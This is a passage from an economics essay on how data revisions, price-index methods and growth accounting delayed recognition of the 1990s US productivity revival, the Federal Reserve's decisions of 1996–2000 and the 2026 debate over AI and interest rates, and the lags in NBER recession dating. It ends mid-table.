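Under the old rule, GDP contains only the policies, because their price already covers the cost of the software. Under the new rule, the software also counts as output because it is a lasting asset, like a building. Since hours do not change, productivity grows at the same rate as GDP, 2.0 percent under the old rule and 3.6 percent under the new one.

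The new rule always raises the level of output, but it raises growth only if software grows faster than everything else. If the insurer had spent $10 million again in the second year, growth under the new rule would have been 1.8 percent, lower than under the old one. In the actual economy, software investment grew 13.4 percent a year in real terms from 1992 to 1998, when it reached $159 billion.

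BEA estimates that software added 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points to average annual GDP growth in 1989–1998. The nonfarm business sector is about three quarters of GDP, so if nearly all of this growth belongs to that sector, software added 0.20 to 0.27 points to the sector's growth. Estimated productivity growth for 1989–1995 rose by 0.51 points between the 1996 and 2000 vintages. Software would account for two fifths to one half of that earlier understatement, and other changes for the rest.

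Even the new figures relied on a cautious assumption about software. About a third of software investment in 1998 was software that companies and governments wrote for their own use. Because this software isn't sold, BEA values it by what it costs to write. BEA assumed that programmers had little scope to become more efficient at this work, so it let the price of such software rise with their pay. If programmers did become more efficient, the revised data still understated growth.

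### Prices and services

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If spending rises 5 percent and the index rises 3 percent, real output grows about 2 percent. An index that overstates inflation by one point therefore understates growth by one point. Anderson and Kliesen note that BEA used parts of the consumer price index to measure about 57 percent of business output.

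One flaw in this index was its formula. Suppose two brands of cereal each cost $1.00, and one rises to $1.21. The ordinary average of the two price changes is 10.5 percent. But many shoppers will switch to the cheaper brand, and a geometric mean, the square root of 1.21 × 1.00, allows for this and gives an increase of 10 percent. BEA had already used geometric-mean indexes for the years from 1995 on. In 1999 it extended them back to 1978, which lowered measured inflation and raised real growth in the earlier years.

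The change also removed a false sign of faster growth. Until October 1999, BEA's figures used one consumer price formula for the years before 1995 and another, which gave lower inflation, for the years from 1995 on. This alone would have made growth appear to speed up in 1995, the year to which economists now date the revival. The new figures for the earlier years probably help explain why the revision did not make the measured acceleration larger, even though software investment was booming.

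Improvements in quality were harder to deal with. If a new computer costs as much as the old one but is twice as fast, the buyer gets more for the same money, and the price index should fall. For computers, BEA used hedonic indexes, which estimate how much of a machine's price reflects features such as speed and memory. Some economists thought these indexes fell too fast. They argued that people used ever more powerful computers to type letters but did not type them appreciably faster. Triplett replies that buyers paid for the extra capacity, whether or not they put it to good use. Studies in other countries had found similarly steep falls in computer prices.

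Outside high technology, statisticians had few ways to adjust for quality, especially in services. The official figures of early 1997 imply something odd about this part of the economy. From 1993 to 1996, manufacturing productivity grew 3.1 percent a year on average, while productivity in the whole nonfarm business sector grew 0.45 percent. Manufacturing accounted for about 18 percent of business employment. Weighting by employment gives a rough estimate for everyone else:

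(0.45 − 0.18 × 3.1) / 0.82 ≈ −0.1

The comparison suggests that workers outside manufacturing became slightly less productive over four years in which their employers spent heavily on computers. BLS warns that it builds the two series from different sources, so this is only an indication.

Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, economists at the Federal Reserve, examined this puzzle in a 1999 article. They found that measured productivity had fallen over long periods in some service industries. This was hard to believe because businesses in those industries continued to make profits. More likely, statisticians were missing some of what they produced. In banking, for example, BEA adopted a new measure of activity in 1999 that included cash machine transactions and electronic transfers, and so captured more of the industry's productivity growth.

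The revision greatly changed estimates for services. Anderson and Kliesen cite two studies by William Gullickson and Michael Harper, who worked on productivity measurement at BLS. In 1999, before the revision, Gullickson and Harper estimated that industries outside manufacturing had contributed nothing to TFP growth in the private business sector. With the revised data, they put the contribution at 0.5 percentage points a year in 1990–1995 and 0.6 in 1995–1999. Here too, the correction was almost as large before the revival as during it.

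By 2005, the published data showed that productivity growth in services had more than doubled around 1995. *1990s Acceleration in Labor Productivity*, a later article by Anderson and Kliesen, concludes that services led the revival, ahead of a strong manufacturing sector. Several economists who had found services stagnant applied the same methods to newer data and reversed their conclusions within two or three years.

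The late corrections to services figures fit a pattern that the economist Zvi Griliches described in 1994. Good data on manufacturing arrive quickly, so statisticians revise those figures early and often. For services they have to extrapolate, and the figures may hardly change for years because no better data are available.

### How economists changed their minds

Economists who tried to resolve the Solow paradox mostly used growth accounting, a method that divides output growth among its sources:

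output growth = (computers' share × growth of computers) + (other capital's share × its growth) + (labor's share × its growth) + TFP growth

Each share is the fraction of total costs that goes to that input. If computers account for 1 percent of costs and their quantity grows 20 percent a year, they add 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points to annual growth. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel in 1994, and Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh in 1995, found contributions of about this size. Computers made up at most about 2 percent of the capital stock, so even very fast growth could not add much. When Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, the contribution rose to only 0.3 or 0.4 points.

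On this view there was no paradox, because computers were not yet "everywhere" in any sense that mattered for growth. Triplett lists six other explanations, including that services were badly measured and that a new technology takes decades to show its effects, as electricity did. Some researchers thought the gains were real but hidden in the averages. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that computers affected each industry differently, so researchers had to look below the economy-wide figures to find their effect.

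The small-share explanation held up well for the 1980s, but it allowed for computers to become more important as companies bought more of them and their share rose. Triplett's paper came out in May 1998, just as the published data were beginning to show faster growth, and still focused on explaining the slowdown after 1973.

Two years later the same researchers gave a different answer. Oliner and Sichel's *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) and Jorgenson and Stiroh's *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000) both gave information technology a central role. Anderson and Kliesen summarize the results of the two teams, including later updates. About three fifths of the acceleration in labor productivity came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment to work with, and some 80 percent of this was information technology. The rest came from faster TFP growth, and about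 half of that came from developments in information technology, mainly more efficient production of semiconductors. Multiplying these fractions gives its total share of the acceleration:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

About two thirds of the revival therefore came from making or using information technology. The method had not changed since the mid-1990s, but the data now included a boom in computer investment.

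The result depends heavily on price data, because Oliner and Sichel inferred productivity growth at semiconductor makers from how fast chip prices were falling. The official price index for chips began to fall much faster in early 1997. Mike Holdway, who worked on the index at BLS, thought the most likely reason was that the agency had begun to collect prices from catalogs and industry publications as well as from manufacturers. If so, some of the acceleration in chip makers' productivity reflected a change in data collection. This would change the estimate of how much of the revival came from semiconductors, but it casts less doubt on the revival itself.

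Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was the best-known skeptic. He argued that much of the faster growth was cyclical, because companies in a boom get more out of the workers they have, and that the rest came from computer making. By his calculations, productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90 percent of the economy. This was a reasonable reading of the data he had, in which productivity in services was still flat. Better TFP data might have helped settle the matter, but they came slowly. BLS did not publish TFP figures that included software until September 2000, and they ended in 1998, for which it reported growth of 1.5 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2000).

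Gordon raised his estimate of trend growth in labor productivity from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003. In 2000 he was still asking in an article title whether the "New Economy" measured up to the great inventions of the past, but by 2003 he was writing about "exploding productivity growth".

According to Anderson and Kliesen, the 2001 recession persuaded many of the remaining doubters. Productivity growth had usually fallen in recessions, so a merely cyclical revival should have faded, but productivity growth increased instead. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because productivity also appeared to rise in the 2007–2009 recession, after the trend had already slowed.

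Gordon was also partly right about the cycle. In its 2001 revision, BEA lowered its estimates of output, which cut productivity growth over the latest nine quarters from 3.05 to 2.28 percent a year. CBO had just raised its projection for the next decade to 2.7 percent, but went back to 2.2 percent in 2002.

In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008), Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh traced how estimates had changed and concluded that economists recognized the importance of information technology only after the investment boom of the late 1990s. They also projected that private-sector productivity would grow about 2.4 percent a year over the next decade, although the next slowdown had already been under way for several years.

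### How long recognition took

Economists usually date the acceleration to 1995, although Anderson and Kliesen note that growth in the revised data had begun to rise even earlier. Measured from mid-1995, the recognition lag ranged from two years to more than six, depending on what counts as recognition.

| Marker of recognition | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Published data first suggest an acceleration | Third quarter of 1997 | About 2 years |
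| Published data clearly show it | Mid-1998 | About 3 years |
| CBO projects trend growth above 2 percent | Early 2000 | About 4½ years |
| Council of Economic Advisers projects 2.3 percent | By early 2001 | Up to 5½ years |
| Productivity growth holds up in a recession | During or after 2001 | About 6 years or more |

The best single estimate of the delay in recognizing the revival is about four and a half years. Mid-1998 is too early a date for recognition, because a similar burst of growth had faded only a few years before. Even with the mid-1998 data, CBO raised its projection of trend growth only from 1.5 to 1.8 percent in 1999. In 2000 it raised the projection to 2.3 percent, more than double the figure from three years earlier. Gordon's estimate reached nearly the same level that year, and by then the main growth-accounting studies were consistently finding that the acceleration was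 real. Waiting for evidence from the recession would be too strict, because productivity growth in a recession can be misleading.

The council took about as long to raise its trend estimate after 1995 as it had to lower it after 1973, even though statistical agencies had better data and faster computers in the 1990s.

Errors in the first estimates explain only part of this delay. Most of it came from waiting for more years of data. The largest error concerned 1996, and BLS corrected it within a year. If BLS had reported 1.9 percent for 1996 in February 1997 instead of 0.8, forecasters would still have had only one good year after two decades of slow growth, and few would have changed their projections. The acceleration was already visible by the time of the 1999 revision.

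Private forecasters also raised their estimates of productivity growth late, and then by more. The average forecast in a survey by Blue Chip Economic Indicators implied long-run productivity growth of about 1.4 percent a year in January 1997 and about 2.7 percent by September 2000. Fernald's tests place the end of fast growth between late 2003 and early 2006, so about half of the fast-growth period had passed by the time forecasters accepted the new trend.

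## The Federal Reserve's decisions before the 1990s revival was confirmed

In September 1996 the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, although unemployment had fallen to 5.1 percent. *Can Congress sway the Fed?* (Arena, 1996) had reported the day before that most economists expected an increase. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, suspected that productivity was growing faster than the official figures indicated, but published data did not clearly support an acceleration until mid-1998. The episode became the best-known case of a policymaker acting on a suspected structural break without official confirmation. In 2026 officials and economists argued over whether it justified lower interest rates during the AI boom.

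### Why a faster trend matters to a central bank

Higher wages raise a company's labor costs, and higher productivity spreads those costs over more output:

growth in unit labor costs = wage growth − productivity growth

Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, used meeting transcripts to study how the Federal Reserve's policy committee reasoned in these years. Most members assumed that companies set prices by adding a margin to unit labor costs, the labor cost of each unit of output, so they expected faster productivity growth to hold inflation down. For example, if wages rise 4 percent and productivity rises 1 percent, unit labor costs rise 3 percent. If productivity growth increases to 2.5 percent and wages still rise 4 percent, unit labor costs rise only 1.5 percent.

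This effect fades if workers eventually win raises that match their productivity. Faster growth also increases demand. If trend growth rises by one percentage point, the economy can produce about 1 percent more after one year and about 10 percent more after ten. But households that expect higher incomes may spend more immediately, companies invest to serve a larger market, and share prices rise. Demand can then grow faster than supply, and the central bank has to raise interest rates to contain inflation. A central bank that believes trend growth has risen can therefore justify either low or high rates.

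### What the committee heard and decided

Well before 1996, Greenspan began to suspect that trend productivity growth had risen. The transcripts that Anderson and Kliesen quote show him asking about it in August 1992, when the staff put the trend at 1 percent a year. David Stockton, a staff economist, answered that productivity usually rises quickly early in a recovery, and that the same pattern had misled many people in the early 1980s. He said the trend might have improved, "but I wouldn't bet on it at this point."

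That December, Greenspan told the committee that long-term growth might have risen because companies finally had the software to make full use of their computers. He cited Microsoft's market value and a breakfast with manufacturers who thought their reorganization had only begun. The official figures then weakened. Despite Greenspan's suspicion, the committee raised the federal funds rate by three percentage points in the year from February 1994. Kliesen calls this one of the most notable episodes in the Federal Reserve's history.

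Greenspan returned to the idea in December 1995, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, who had found that industry needed a long time to reorganize around electric power. Greenspan thought computers were having a similar effect, but that it was hard to see in the productivity figures, mainly because "the data are lousy". Statisticians counted a blast furnace as investment, for example, but not the training a company gave its workers. He called this a hypothesis that nobody could confirm for five to ten years. The committee cut the funds rate to about 5.5 percent that day, but the Federal Reserve (1995) attributed the cut to better inflation figures and did not mention productivity in its announcement.

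By September 1996 the funds rate was 5.25 percent, and the published data showed productivity growing only 0.6 percent a year over the latest nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) record the evidence against those data. Companies in many industries reported large gains from reorganization and new equipment, and recent orders pointed to more spending on computers. Profit margins had widened even though wages were rising faster and companies said they could not raise prices. The committee also found it "implausible" that, as the official figures showed, productivity had risen fairly sharply in manufacturing but had been falling for many years in unincorporated businesses, most of which provided services.

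The argument from profits rests on simple accounting. If prices equal unit labor costs plus a margin, then approximately:

productivity growth = wage growth − price inflation + growth in the margin

If wages rise 3.5 percent, prices rise 2 percent and wider profit margins account for half a point of the price increase, productivity must be growing 2 percent. Susan Phillips, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, used the same logic in November, according to the *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting*. With upward pressure on wages, she expected lower profits, higher prices or better productivity. She saw none of these in the data, so she doubted the productivity figures.

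Corrado and Slifman began their study of services in 1996 at Greenspan's request. Anderson and Kliesen report that the study found measured productivity at unincorporated service businesses had fallen about half a percent a year over two decades, and that the price indexes were the suspected cause. Greenspan later described the study as his key research evidence against colleagues who wanted to raise rates immediately.

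Few of those colleagues were convinced that productivity had accelerated, and the staff remained skeptical. The September minutes described the figures as probably too low, but the implications for inflation as "not clear-cut". Wide profit margins could absorb higher wages only for a time. Gary Stern, who led the Minneapolis Fed, voted for a modest rate increase because long periods of tight labor markets had usually ended in rising inflation.

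The other 11 members voted to hold the rate, but the committee also said that its next move was more likely to be up than down. Productivity was only one of its reasons for holding. The expansion seemed to be slowing, and inflation excluding food and energy was steady or falling. Members also expected any rise in inflation to be small and gradual, so waiting seemed to carry little risk.

In November, Greenspan himself put more weight on another explanation for low inflation, that workers had accepted smaller raises in exchange for job security. He called this "clearly a transitory phenomenon" and warned that prices would come under pressure if wages outran productivity, however badly statisticians measured it. Two other board members, Laurence Meyer and Janet Yellen, worried that the economy was living on "borrowed time". The staff had just lowered its estimate of the natural rate of unemployment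 to 5.6 percent. Yellen welcomed the change but thought the data could not yet support an estimate as low as 5.2 percent.

In February 1997, Greenspan told the committee that the one thing it knew about the official productivity data was that "they are wrong". Seven weeks later the committee raised the funds rate to about 5.5 percent, the first increase in more than two years (CNNfn, *Fed hikes U.S. rates*, 1997). The Federal Reserve (1997) explained that persistently strong demand was increasing the risk of inflation. Weisbrot (1997) objected that there was hardly any sign of accelerating inflation.

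The celebrated decision not to raise interest rates in September 1996 postponed a quarter-point increase by six months. It mattered more that the committee then did not raise rates again until mid-1999, while unemployment continued to fall.

### From a welcome surprise to a source of inflation

Anderson and Kliesen conclude that reports from companies formed the first impressions of a productivity revival, that these led Greenspan to distrust the data and the forecasts, and that revised data later bore him out. The staff's estimates of trend productivity growth changed mostly after 1998:

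| Meeting | Staff estimate of trend growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| August 1992 | 1.0 |
| May 1998 | 1.5 |
| March 1999 | 1.9 |
| June 1999 | 2.25 |
| February 2000 | 3.0 |
| March 2000 | 3.2 |
| August 2000 | 3.5 for 2000, 3.75 for 2001 |

At a meeting in May 1999, regional Fed presidents asked whether the staff could distinguish a better trend from a cyclical upswing. Greenspan replied, "I don't see how we will know which is which until after the fact."

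As members came to accept the faster trend, they worried more about demand. The staff simulated productivity growing one percentage point faster for ten years, starting in 1999. In the simulation, inflation improved only temporarily because investment and consumption rose faster than supply. Alfred Broaddus, who led the Richmond Fed, used this argument in May 1999 to call for a rate increase. He pointed out that some households and businesses would borrow against their future incomes before the economy could produce the extra output. Spending by American households and businesses had grown at an annualized rate of 7.5 percent in the first quarter.

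Greenspan accepted the mechanism but resisted the conclusion for some months. In October he spoke to the committee about what he called the second derivative of productivity. The staff assumed in their models that productivity growth would level off, but in the data it had been increasing by about half a percentage point a year since early 1997. He argued that if it kept increasing, strong demand would not necessarily mean the economy was overheating. But by February 2000 he was telling members that only higher market interest rates could remove the extra demand created by rising share prices.

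The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent in less than a year, starting in mid-1999. At the May 2000 meeting, which brought the rate to its peak, Greenspan again rejected an official productivity figure, the staff's estimate of 1.5 percent growth in the first quarter, which was based on published data. He said he did not believe it "for a fraction of a second", because profit margins were still widening and corporate income figures implied growth of 6 percent. His distrust of the official figures had been an argument for leaving rates unchanged in 1996, but now it supported a half-point increase.

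BEA's 2001 revision went the other way, lowering estimated productivity growth over a period that included the disputed quarter. By then a recession had begun, and in January 2002 the federal funds rate was 1.75 percent. Edward Gramlich, a board member, had suggested in June 2000 that the committee might already have raised rates enough. The staff's forecast of 3.75 percent trend growth was also too high, since growth averaged a little over 3 percent even in the fast decade that began in 1995.

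### Baker's objection

In the popular account of 1996, Greenspan saw that the economy could grow faster because productivity was better than the official figures suggested. The economist Baker objects that this makes no sense, because statistics that understated productivity growth would also have understated output growth. The economy's actual growth, as well as its potential growth, would then have been higher than people thought.

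Suppose statisticians overstate inflation by one percentage point, and the labor force can supply 1 percent more hours each year. All figures are in percent a year:

| | Official figures | True figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending on output | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Inflation | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Output growth | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Growth in hours worked | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Productivity growth | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Sustainable output growth (productivity + 1.0) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
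| Output growth above the sustainable rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the same in both columns. Hours grow half a point faster than the labor force can supply them, so unemployment falls just as fast and the labor market tightens just as much. Baker thought the real disagreement was over the natural rate of unemployment, which many economists then put at about 6 percent.

The argument from services cannot answer this objection on its own. Measured productivity in those businesses had been falling for two decades, so the error long predated 1995. It suggested that growth had been understated all along, but it could not show a structural break in 1995. The 1999 revisions to GDP could not show one either, since they raised growth before and after 1995 by about the same amount.

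By contrast, if true productivity growth rises from 1 to 2 percent and wages do not respond, unit labor costs grow one percentage point more slowly, whether or not the statistics capture the change. Unemployment can then stay lower for a while without raising inflation. Stockton told Greenspan in February 1998 that productivity had at most a marginal statistical effect on wages and that its first effects would appear in profits. Wide profit margins were therefore better evidence for Greenspan's case than the odd figures for services, although slow wage growth could also widen margins.

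The committee also had direct evidence on unemployment. In November 1996, Robert Parry of the San Francisco Fed reported that equations based on past relationships had overpredicted inflation by a wide margin in the latest quarter. A member could conclude from this that the natural rate of unemployment had fallen, without any view on productivity. The staff also thought the official index overstated consumer price inflation by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. If so, the Federal Reserve was closer to stable prices than it appeared. This was a reason to tolerate some risk, but it did not show that the economy had spare capacity.

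### How much was luck?

Greenspan later wrote that the early evidence for a technological revolution had been "only marginal and inconclusive". He first suspected one in December 1992, more than two years before the date usually given for the acceleration in productivity. Even in the revised data, productivity grew only about 1.5 percent a year between 1989 and 1995. If he had cut rates because of that first suspicion, he would have been responding to a break that had not yet happened.

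Inflation also stayed low for reasons that had little to do with productivity. Benefit costs grew slowly in 1996, and cheap imports helped later. In October 1999, Meyer listed nine forces that could raise inflation, and several were reversals of this earlier good fortune, including higher import and energy prices. Inflation rose from 1 to 2 percent in 1997 and 1998 to 3 to 4 percent between early 2000 and mid-2001. If import and energy prices had turned in 1997 instead, the decision to wait might now be remembered as a mistake.

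Good judgment played a part as well as luck. Greenspan identified computers and software as the likely cause of the revival years before most forecasters raised their projections. He also had a better reason to wait to raise rates in 1996 than officials had to ease policy in August 1970, when inflation was above 4 percent. In 1996, underlying inflation was steady or falling even though unemployment was low, and the committee could raise rates if that changed.

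### The argument over the precedent in 2026

President Trump chose Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve at the end of January 2026. *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (Kedia, 2026) reports that Warsh based much of his case for lower interest rates on a productivity boom he expected from AI. Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* quotes him as saying that policymakers who wait for the data may act too late: "So they're going to have to make a bet." He compared their position with Greenspan's in 1993 and 1994. Those years are a poor precedent for cutting rates, because the productivity revival had not yet begun and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in February 1994, eventually by three percentage points.

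Mary Daly, who leads the San Francisco Fed, drew a more cautious lesson in a speech on February 17. She praised Greenspan's early insight into computers and the internet, but said there was little sign yet that AI was fundamentally changing the economy (Bloomberg Law, *Daly Says Fed Officials Should Watch for Signs of AI Impact*, 2026). In the published version, *The AI Moment?* (2026), she advises policymakers to "look for early indicators in the data and in business". This is close to what Greenspan did in 1996, and it does not by itself imply a rate cut.

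Other economists argued that Warsh had misread the history. Furman (2026), in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, called the popular version a "seductive reading" of the record. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed noted that Greenspan had used productivity as a reason to hold off on raising rates, not to slash them (Fortune, 2026). The minutes support Goolsbee. The committee cut rates in December 1995, but it gave lower inflation as the reason.

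In May, Goolsbee also distinguished between unexpected and expected productivity surges, as Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes. If a surge comes as a surprise, as in 1995, supply grows before people adjust their spending, and the central bank has more room to lower rates. If people already expect the surge to continue, as in 1999, they spend in advance, and the central bank may need to raise rates. Broaddus had made essentially the same argument earlier.

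Greenspan died in June 2026, shortly after Warsh became chair. That week Karl Smith of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, urged the Federal Reserve to "look beyond backward-looking statistics" and avoid choking off investment in AI. In *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, he writes that Greenspan raised rates "slowly and steadily" in 1994, which seems a poor description of a rise of three percentage points in a year. He also leaves out the increases of 1997 and 1999–2000. Smith expects companies to borrow trillions of dollars to build data centers. That spending would raise demand years before much of the extra output arrived, which on Goolsbee's reasoning points toward higher rates.

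Inflation is an even bigger difference between the two periods. Low inflation was the committee's best evidence in 1996 that the economy had room to grow, while Smith acknowledges that inflation in 2026 was stuck above the 2 percent target. Real interest rates were also higher in 1996. Late that year the funds rate was about 2¼ points above the consumer price inflation that Parry and private forecasters expected for the following year. In early 2026 it was about 3.6 percent, less than 1.6 points above inflation. Greenspan had asked his colleagues to postpone an increase from a fairly high rate, and with inflation low, they had time to find out whether he was right. A cut in 2026 would have started from a lower real rate, with inflation already too high.

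## How long the United States takes to date its recessions

Recessions take less time to confirm than changes in trend productivity growth, but the wait is long compared with the recessions themselves. Since 1980, the official announcement of a recession's start has come an average of about seven months after the economy peaked, and the announcement of its end about 15 months after the low point. In three of the six recessions, the economy had already reached its low point by the month the recession's start was announced.

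### Who decides, and on what evidence

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, dates American recessions. It published its first dates in 1929, and in 1961 the Commerce Department began reprinting NBER's dates in a monthly publication without endorsing them. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the government publishes no chronology of its own. Since 1978, a committee of economists appointed by NBER's president has chosen the dates. Robert Hall of Stanford University chaired it for 46 years, until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024. Robert Gordon, who was skeptical of the 1990s productivity revival, took part in the 2008 and 2020 decisions.

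The committee identifies peaks, the months when economic activity is highest before a significant decline, and troughs, the months when it is lowest before a sustained rise. A recession runs from the month after the peak through the month of the trough. It ends when the economy starts to grow again, which can be long before conditions are good. The recession that followed the December 2007 peak ended in June 2009, but payroll employment did not pass its earlier high until May 2014.

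To count as a recession, a decline must be deep, spread across the economy and last more than a few months, though an extreme result on one of these criteria can partly make up for a weak result on another. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* lists six monthly series that the committee follows:

- real personal income less transfers, which leaves out payments, such as unemployment benefits, that do not come from production
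- employment according to the survey of employers (payrolls)
- employment according to the survey of households
- real consumer spending
- real sales in manufacturing and in wholesale and retail trade
- industrial production, which covers factories, mines and utilities

In recent decades the committee has put the most weight on the first two, but it has no fixed formula. It chooses the quarter of each turning point separately, giving equal weight to real GDP and real GDI.

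Newspapers often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. The committee rejects this rule because two very small declines would satisfy it, it ignores jobs and income, and it cannot identify the month a recession began or ended. The 2001 recession does not meet this definition.

The GDP figures for 2001 have also changed a great deal. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat 2025, last updated October 2026) cites the economist James Hamilton, who points out that the figures published in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of that year they showed GDP falling in three successive quarters of 2001. Today's figures do not show even two successive declines within the recession. The committee dated the peak to March 2001 before any of these revisions and has kept that date.

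### Dates that the committee will not have to move

The committee waits because it wants its dates to be final. It announces a peak only when it is confident that the decline would count as a recession even if activity began to rise again at once, and a trough only when it is confident that any new decline would be a separate recession. It also allows time for the usual data revisions. Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist who took part in the 2008 decision, has written that the committee's priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive". The committee has never changed a date it has announced, although NBER revised some of its dates before 1978.

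The table uses the committee's own list. Each lag runs from the month of the turning point to the month of the announcement.

| Peak | Start announced | Lag (months) | Trough | End announced | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 8, 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 8, 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 22, 1992 | 21 |
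| March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 |
| Average | | 7.3 | | | 15.2 |

Four of these recessions lasted eight months or less, so even an ordinary lag covered most of the downturn. The committee announced the recession's start after the trough in 1991 and 2020, in the month of the trough in 2001, and one month before it in 1980. Only the announcements of January 1982 and December 2008 came with much of the recession ahead.

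The committee recognized the 1980–1981 expansion even later relative to how long the expansion lasted. On July 8, 1981, it announced that the economy had been growing since the previous July. It later dated the next peak to July 1981, so the expansion ended in the same month that the committee announced it.

The end of a recession takes longer to date than the start, partly because economic indicators recover at different times. Unemployment kept rising for 15 months after the March 1991 trough, and payrolls kept falling for eight months after the June 2009 trough. The committee also has to rule out a relapse. It treated the downturns of 1980 and 1981–1982 as two recessions partly because the main indicators had rebounded strongly in between. It could judge how strong that rebound was only after several months of growth.

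### A year to recognize December 2007

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) appeared a week after the end of what turned out to be the peak month. It gives March 2001 as the most recent peak and explains that the committee tends to identify peaks only many months after they occur. It also describes real GDP as "the single best measure of aggregate economic activity".

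Some members already suspected a turn. Later that month, caveatbettor's blog post *NBER members weigh in on the recession outlook* (2008) relayed comments that the Wall Street Journal had collected. Hall said the economy was flat at best and had "stopped growing", and that the December employment report had led the committee to start discussing the data early. Martin Feldstein, then NBER's president, thought a recession in 2008 was more likely than not.

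The announcement came almost 11 months after the memo. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) shows how much the series still disagreed about when the economy had peaked:

| Series | Peak, in the data available in December 2008 |
|---|---|
| Real GDI | Third quarter of 2007 |
| Employment, household survey | November 2007 |
| Employment, payroll survey | December 2007 |
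| Real personal income less transfers | December 2007 |
| Industrial production | January 2008 |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 |
| Real GDP | Second quarter of 2008 |

GDP, which the committee had considered the best measure in January, gave the latest date. It had fallen slightly in the last quarter of 2007, risen in the next two quarters and fallen slightly in the third quarter of 2008. By the two-quarter rule, there was still no recession on the day the committee declared one that was already 11 months old. BEA later made large revisions to its estimates of 2008 output.

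The committee relied on the other evidence instead. Payrolls had fallen every month since December 2007, and industrial production in October was 4.7 percent lower than in January. But much of this evidence was recent. Real income less transfers had stayed just below its peak until June and then declined, and real sales had risen until June. Apart from the employment figures, the evidence for the first half of 2008 could reasonably be read as showing a stalled economy.

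Outside economists had the same difficulty. Michaillat recounts that in August 2008 Edward Leamer circulated a paper arguing that the economy was certainly not in recession. Leamer's test used employment, industrial production and unemployment through June. A model that predicted recessions from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had estimated the probability at 50 percent in April 2007, but at 0.1 percent by August 20, 2008.

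### Four months to recognize February 2020

The pandemic recession was much easier to identify. Between February and April 2020, unemployment rose from 3.5 to 14.8 percent and industrial production fell by about 17 percent. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) reports that payrolls, consumer spending and real income less transfers reached clear peaks in February.

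The employment data for these months had serious flaws. The payroll survey counts people on paid furlough as employed. Both employment surveys also missed the layoffs of late March, so the committee turned to unemployment insurance claims, which it normally gives little weight. BLS also used claims for its productivity figures. The flaws were small compared with the collapse in 2020, but they might have hidden the turn in a mild downturn.

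The committee would normally have waited to see whether the decline lasted more than a few months, but it decided that this one was so deep and widespread that it was a recession even if it proved brief. By the time the committee announced this, the recession had been over for more than a month. A very deep fall makes the start of a recession obvious but does not help in judging whether a recovery will last, so the committee did not confirm the end until July 2021. That was 15 months after the trough, the same delay as after the trough of 2009.

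### How much of the lag is caution?

Some delay is unavoidable. If the economy peaks in December, the first sign in the payroll figures is a decline in January, which BLS reports in early February. Counted as in the table above, the minimum lag is therefore about two months, compared with an average of 7.3. The rest of the delay comes from waiting for more months of data, for revisions and for other series to show the same downturn.

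A fixed statistical rule can show how much of this waiting comes from the committee's caution. The economists Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger proposed one in 2008. They model the economy as always in either expansion or recession, and estimate the probability of each from four monthly series. Their rule identifies a turning point only after the probability of recession has stayed high or low long enough to rule out a passing swing. For a recovery, it must stay below 20 percent for three months in a row.

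Econbrowser's *Calling recessions in real time*, a post by Hamilton, describes how the rule would have performed from 2007 to 2009 with the data available at the time:

| | Rule | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Start declared | January 1, 2009 | December 1, 2008 |
| First month of recession | February 2008 | January 2008 |
| Recovery declared | January 2010 | September 20, 2010 |
| First month of recovery | July 2009 | July 2009 |

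The rule would have announced the recession a month after the committee did and dated its start one month too late. It would have announced the recovery eight months before the committee did and dated it correctly. But it would also have come close to a serious error. Judging by the model's latest probabilities in January 2009, the recession might have ended by October 2008. It actually continued for eight months after that October.

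Michaillat makes a longer comparison, using unemployment and job vacancies because agencies hardly revise either. He built 95,832 indicators by smoothing and combining the two series. Each indicator gives an early warning when it crosses a lower threshold, meaning a recession is possible, and a final warning when it crosses an upper one, meaning a recession is certain. He discarded every indicator that had missed a recession or raised a false alarm in the past. He then simulated an algorithm that chose among the remaining ones at several dates since 1978, each time using only earlier data. The table shows the number of months from the first month of each recession to the two warnings and to the committee's announcement. The committee's lags are one month shorter here because the count starts in the month after the peak.

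| First month of recession | Early warning | Final warning | Committee |
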